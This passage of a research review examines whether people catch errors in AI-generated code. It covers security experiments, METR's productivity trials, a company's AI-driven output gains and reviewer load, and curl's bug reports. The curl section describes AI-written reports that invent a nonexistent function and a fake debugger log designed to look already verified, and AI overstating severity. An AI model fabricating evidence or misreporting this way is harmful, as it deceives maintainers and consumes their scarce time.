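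On four of the five tasks that counted, the people with the assistant wrote secure code less often than those without it. In the database task, 36% of them wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the other group. In this attack, someone enters database commands where the program expects ordinary text. On every task, the people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure on average than the other group did.

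The evidence that the assistant made code less secure weakened when Perry and colleagues adjusted for participants' backgrounds and the number of comparisons. After these adjustments, the difference was not significant on any single task, and for all the tasks together it fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.056).

Related studies have had mixed results. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. Sandoval and colleagues tested 58 students and found that those with an assistant introduced at most 10% more critical security bugs. Asare and colleagues tested 25 students and professionals and found that Copilot improved security only on the harder problem.

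Mousavi and colleagues then ran an experiment with 44 professional Java developers. Each did one of two tasks with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and the other without it. One task was to set up a secure connection to a server. The other was to let a program read the number of unread messages in a user's Gmail account, with the user's permission. The developers knew the researchers would judge security as well as whether the program worked.

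Twenty of 22 developers got the Gmail program to work with Copilot, taking 23 minutes on average, compared with ten of 22 without it, who took 62 minutes. But nobody wrote a fully secure solution to either task, with or without Copilot. For example, none of the connection programs checked that the server's name matched the one on its certificate, so an attacker could have posed as the server.

After each task, the developers rated their agreement with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". They disagreed in only 11 of 88 cases, eight without Copilot and three with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of these professionals failed to recognise the problems in their code even when they had written it without an assistant, whereas Perry and colleagues had linked overconfidence to using one.

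Knowing about a particular danger may help more than general experience. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, people who had taken a security class wrote more secure code, although the result was barely significant (p = 0.049). On the encryption task, people with security experience copied 9% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 22% for the others.

### Why people miss the mistakes

The experiments demonstrate some of the reasons directly and make others plausible.

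People who don't know what the right result looks like have nothing to compare the answer with, though the experimental evidence for this is indirect. In the tests by Zi and colleagues, students who had misunderstood the problem predicted the code's output correctly in 18% of tasks, compared with 42% for those who had understood it. Stronger students probably do better at both, so the difference doesn't prove that misunderstanding the problem caused the wrong predictions. Knowing the right result isn't enough to notice an error, since nearly all of the students at some point assumed that the code would produce that result.

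It can also be hard to know which detail to check. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging assertions. When these programmers tried an example that might break an assertion, they were usually already suspicious of it. So programmers may never try the example that would expose a mistake that looks fine. The experiments show that people overlook details they could have checked, such as the repeated 1 or the missing holidays, but not whether they failed to think of the check or didn't bother with it.

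The evidence that readers take polish as a sign of accuracy comes mainly from what Kabir's participants said about themselves. The closest experimental test is by Kaufman and colleagues, who added comments to the assertions. Some comments described the assertion exactly, while others left out part of what it checked. People with an incomplete comment were more confident than people with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5), but less accurate than people with an exact comment. So an explanation can raise confidence without improving judgment, but it is only plausible that a polished tone has the same effect.

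Tests often cover only the obvious case. Perry and colleagues describe a participant whose assistant wrote code for signing messages but left out an import. The participant added the library named in the error message, wrote some tests, which passed, and submitted an insecure solution. Another participant tested a C function for adding commas to large numbers. The tests passed, although the code set aside too little memory for the text. These cases show that faulty code can pass the tests people write, but not how often it does. Fixing a visible error may also make people feel that they have already checked the code, though none of the experiments tested this.

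An error message doesn't much help someone who can't interpret it. Prather and colleagues observed one student who had accepted code from Copilot that lacked a closing curly brace, which marks the end of a block of code. The student added one at the line given in the error message, but that was the wrong place. The program then compiled but failed every test, so the compiler no longer flagged the mistake. Another student accidentally deleted the word `if`, and the compiler reported a missing semicolon. The student pasted only that message into ChatGPT, which suggested putting a semicolon after a brace. ChatGPT found the real fault once it had the code as well.

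These examples show a limit of Simon Willison's argument that running code exposes invented functions. The error appears, but a beginner may not know what to do about it. Agents that read error messages and fix the code themselves probably make this less of a problem than it was in 2024.

Many people would ask the same model to check its answer. Mousavi and colleagues tested this by reopening 38 of the developers' chats with Copilot and asking it to improve the code "based on security best practices". It corrected 13 of the 14 programs that used an outdated security protocol or didn't specify one. It added the missing check of the server's name in 42% of cases and recommended one in 45% of the rest. But in the Gmail programs it never mentioned three of the missing safeguards. A second request can therefore find real faults, but the code may still be unsafe even if the model reports no others.

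The experiment covered only security faults, so it did not show that a model would often stand by a flag it had invented, though this is plausible.

### Losing the skill to check

Using an assistant may also make people worse at finding later mistakes. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 developers complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All of them used Python regularly, but Trio was new to them. Half had access to a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full, correct code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

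According to Anthropic, which ran Shen and Tamkin's study, the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill people need to work out why an answer fails. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin think the group without the assistant learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them on their own.

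How people used the assistant seemed to affect their scores. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. In three, people asked the assistant for explanations or asked it conceptual questions, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people relied on it to write or debug the code, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. But the participants chose how to work, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions.

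The quiz came straight after the tasks and didn't ask anyone to find mistakes in an AI's answer. The results show that people learned less about Trio in one session, which would probably make a later mistake about Trio harder to notice. It would take a longer study to find out whether the effect lasts for months or extends to skills that people already have.

### What helps people check

In a second survey, of 18 business professionals, Virk and Liu used new analyses that the AI presented in clearly separated steps. Eight of the nine people who saw the pricing analysis in this format noticed that the AI had tried only one price, compared with five of the ten in the first survey. The difference could be due to chance in groups this small, and the format did not substantially change how often people found the other flaws.

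For half of the analyses, each participant also saw two alternatives for each step, such as a different way to measure a model's accuracy. Only four of the nine people who saw alternatives for the pricing analysis noticed its mistake. On four of the other tasks, though, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives made people think harder, even though many were too technical for them to evaluate. A short list of steps is easy to ask for and may help people notice errors, but adding more information doesn't always help.

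In three experiments, participants missed many errors despite warnings. The students tested by Zi and colleagues knew that the code might contain bugs, Virk and Liu's participants saw a warning with every task, and the professional developers knew that security would count. None of these experiments had a comparison group without a warning, so the warnings may have helped somewhat.

In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, even an exact explanatory comment didn't make people significantly more accurate than no comment, although they spent longer on the task. The programmers seemed to do better when they could match each part of an assertion to a phrase in the function's description. A user could imitate this by listing the requirements and looking for each one in the code, but the researchers didn't test that method.

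There is better evidence for asking about a specific risk. Only two of the 44 developers in the Copilot experiment deliberately brought up security with Copilot. One told it to act as a security expert, but the code in its first answer still accepted any certificate, including a forged one. When the developer asked it to double-check the security, it fixed the problem. The other asked for a security review and received sensible advice, but finished the task without following it.

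All 32 students in the experiment by Zi and colleagues said that examples of inputs and outputs were useful, and many traced code by hand to see what it would do. Working out one expected result before running the code takes little effort and would have exposed the function that returned "dog" and "cat". But the students' opinion doesn't prove that examples help, and they did badly even though they had examples for every problem.

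None of these experiments properly tested the most common advice, which is to run the code and check the documentation. Kabir's participants could do both and still missed 39% of the wrong answers, but they had only about four minutes per question, and the study had no comparison group without these tools.

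## Surveys and workplace records of the cost

Most of the experiments lasted minutes or hours, and the participants didn't have to maintain the code afterwards. Surveys and company records cover months of ordinary work.

### What developers report

About 49,000 people took Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, and 31,476 of them answered a question about problems they had met with AI tools. Of those who answered, 66% had encountered "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", 45% reported that debugging AI-generated code takes more time, and 4% had encountered no problems (Stack Overflow, 2025).

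The 66% is a share of everyone who answered, including the 23.5% who said they didn't use AI regularly. If none of these people had ticked "almost right", the share among the others would be 86%. But the question only asked whether people had met the problem, so someone who saw one nearly correct answer all year would have ticked the same box as someone who sees five a day. The 45% also doesn't show how much time the debugging took, or whether the tool had saved more time than that by writing the code.

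The same survey found that 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI output and 33% trusted it. Among those who used agents, 69% agreed that agents had made them more productive. But only 38% agreed that agents had improved their code, and 30% disagreed.

Stack Overflow changed how it asked about trust in its 2026 survey. Of the 14,304 people who answered, 48% trusted AI output when they could easily verify it. Another 16% trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions, 16% for low-risk tasks only, and 7% even for important decisions. Most of the remaining 12% or so didn't trust it for most work tasks. Stack Overflow added up the first four groups and reported that 87% had some trust in AI, compared with 31% a year earlier.

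That comparison doesn't work because a developer who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could honestly say in 2026 that they trust it when they can check it. The 31% is also hard to match to the 2025 results, which give 33%, while ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) quotes the company's figure as 29%. Favourable attitudes to AI tools, which the two surveys measured more similarly, rose from 60% to 62%.

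People may also be wrong about what they have verified, as many programmers were in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues. Still, developers seem to choose tasks where checking is easier, though beginners have few familiar areas to choose from. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% used AI to generate code in areas they knew, and only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

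The survey recruits volunteers mainly through Stack Overflow's channels, so it may underrepresent developers who now ask an AI instead of visiting the site. That would make the results too negative.

### Measured time and believed time

Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), a research organisation that tests AI systems, measured how long programming tasks took instead of asking developers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers worked through 246 tasks in large, established projects that they had known for five years on average. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

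Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%, but it had increased the time by 19%. At that rate, a job that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, rather than the 48 minutes implied by the developers' estimate.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. The newer tools looked better:

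| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so chance could explain either result. METR also considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

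Leaving out the tasks where AI helps most would understate its benefit, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) supports this. It reanalyzes the data and estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Both trials measured the overall effect of AI assistance. The recorded time includes writing requests, waiting for replies and reading them, as well as correcting mistakes, so the 19% slowdown doesn't measure the time lost to wrong answers. A tool could give few wrong answers and still slow down someone who already knows the code well. The more useful finding here is that developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, which means they can't reliably judge how much time it saves or loses them.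 METR remains wary of the very large speedups that some developers reported in the second experiment.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

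The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Developers don't appear to have split their work into smaller pieces to hit the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. It is less certain how much of the increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was a gain of 46%. Two other statistical methods gave smaller gains that weren't significant.

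Quality seemed to hold up. Developers revert a change when they undo it after merging, usually because it broke something. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, even as the share the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

A flood of visibly broken code would have changed that. Suppose that developers normally revert 2% of changes (the figure is made up) and that AI-written changes need reverting three times as often, or 6% of the time. With AI writing 90% of the changes, the overall share would become:

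0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 2% = 5.6%

Nearly three times as many reverts per change would be easy to notice. A steady share of reverted changes still means more reverts in total, because there are more changes. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8.

But a developer reverts a change only after noticing a problem, tracing it to that change and deciding to undo it instead of correcting it. For example, a change might make a sales report count refunds as income, but the monthly totals look reasonable and nobody complains. If an accountant spots the mistake six months later, a developer will probably correct the formula, since other code now depends on the report. The company's records would show a bug fix and no revert. The kind of insecure code that Wu and colleagues tested for is even less likely to be reverted,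 because it works.

He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes. In the 14 days after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code base. But two weeks is too short to catch an error like the one in the sales report, and the check ignored fixes by anyone else. Over the whole period, bug fixes per developer grew about 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general. Developers may have been fixing old faults they had never had time for, or repairing new ones. The researchers had no records from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell which.

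They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and they acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also a favourable case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many newer projects, where the gains were largest.

Vendor data on incidents is less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites figures on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. By May 2026, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than individual output. Faros benefits if managers worry about this. The review also misreports another source, describing METR's estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged in the second experiment, although it went from 19% slower to 18% faster.

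### More code for each reviewer

The clearest burden at the company fell on code reviewers. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The company handled the extra work mainly by having AI review the code. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that a human approved without a comment stayed at around 50%. With twice the workload, approvals without a comment probably followed a quicker look more often than before, though some may still have followed a careful reading. This makes the steady revert rate harder to interpret, because a team that looks less closely will also find less to revert.

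*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in the code projects of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it. Compared with all changes in early 2024, reviewers in June 2026 wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes and 46% as many on other changes. Reviewers therefore commented less even where the researchers detected no AI. Some of those changes may have involved undetected AI, and reviewers with a longer queue may give every change less time.

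### False reports to curl

Curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations and a small team of maintainers. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported security flaws. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, reports that the bounty uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000.

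Then people began sending in reports that an AI had made up. One example in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) placed the fault in a function that doesn't exist. It described a crash that never happens and included an invented log of it from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. A maintainer would ask for such a log as proof, so the report looked as if someone had already checked it.

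The curl project received three or four security reports a week in 2025, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Seven experienced maintainers shared the work of assessing them. Each report took anything from hours to several days and usually involved more than one maintainer. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025, so the number the team had to dismiss for every real one rose from fewer than six to more than 19.

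Besides AI, Stenberg blamed worse reports from humans, though AI may have misled some of those people without it showing. He also blamed people who seemed more interested in finding fault than in helping. Reports to comparable bounty programs, such as those for Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or declined slightly, even though everyone had access to the same AI tools. Curl's experience is therefore a poor guide to the average project's.

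Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, to remove the incentive to make things up. It also promised to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who sent in AI-generated rubbish.

*ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), written in October, describes the false reports as practically gone since the spring and newer reports as typically accurate. It's hard to tell how much ending the bounty contributed to this, because the models were improving at the same time. More reports soon arrived than before, with no bounty and with AI involved in every one, so better models probably explain a good part of the change.

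Accurate reports still take time to check. *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) describes about ten new reports a day and most of a week spent sorting them. Stenberg finds that better reports take longer to assess, since nobody can dismiss them at a glance. The AI's usual mistake now is calling a real bug a security vulnerability when it isn't one, or overstating how serious it is. Running the code doesn't expose this mistake, because the bug really happens, so a maintainer has to work out whether an attacker could use it. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that since 26 October, curl has asked people to file all but the most serious reports in public so that others can help assess them.

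Pull requests caused the project less trouble at first. In January, Stenberg attributed this to some 200 automated checks that a change has to pass before a person reviews it. No such checks exist for written security claims. By October, AI-assisted pull requests were rising steeply as well, and Stenberg suspected that some contributors didn't understand the code their agents had written. Curl now limits each contributor to two open pull requests.

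People who never used the AI did much of the checking, as with OpenCage's support requests and the answers that Stack Overflow banned. A survey of AI users would miss most of that work.

### Why complaints and output disagree

Two thirds of developers complained about answers that were almost right. But a company where AI wrote most of the code doubled its output, and the share it reverted did not rise.

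The simplest explanation is that the complaints and the reverts reflect different mistakes. A developer who complains about an almost-right answer has noticed it, usually before merging anything. A revert means the author and the reviewer both missed a mistake that somebody found later. Developers could therefore catch dozens of bad answers a week without any reverts.

Developers can also save time overall despite frequent mistakes. Suppose a developer asks for help 20 times in a day. Nineteen answers save five minutes each, and one is almost right and wastes 20 minutes. The developer is 75 minutes ahead, but will probably remember the 20 minutes. If the bad answer took two hours to sort out, the developer would lose 25 minutes over the day. METR's first trial shows that a net loss is possible, at least for experts using the tools of early 2025.

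The dates also matter because the complaints come from mid-2025, while the company reached its target in April 2026, after its developers had switched to newer tools and had months of practice. The results of METR's second experiment and curl's reports changed in the same direction over that period.

Another possible explanation is that some of the mistakes are in the merged code and nobody has found them yet. Fewer people were reading the changes closely, and silent failures can take months to surface. To test this, researchers would have to trace each later defect to the change that caused it and compare the AI-written changes with the rest.
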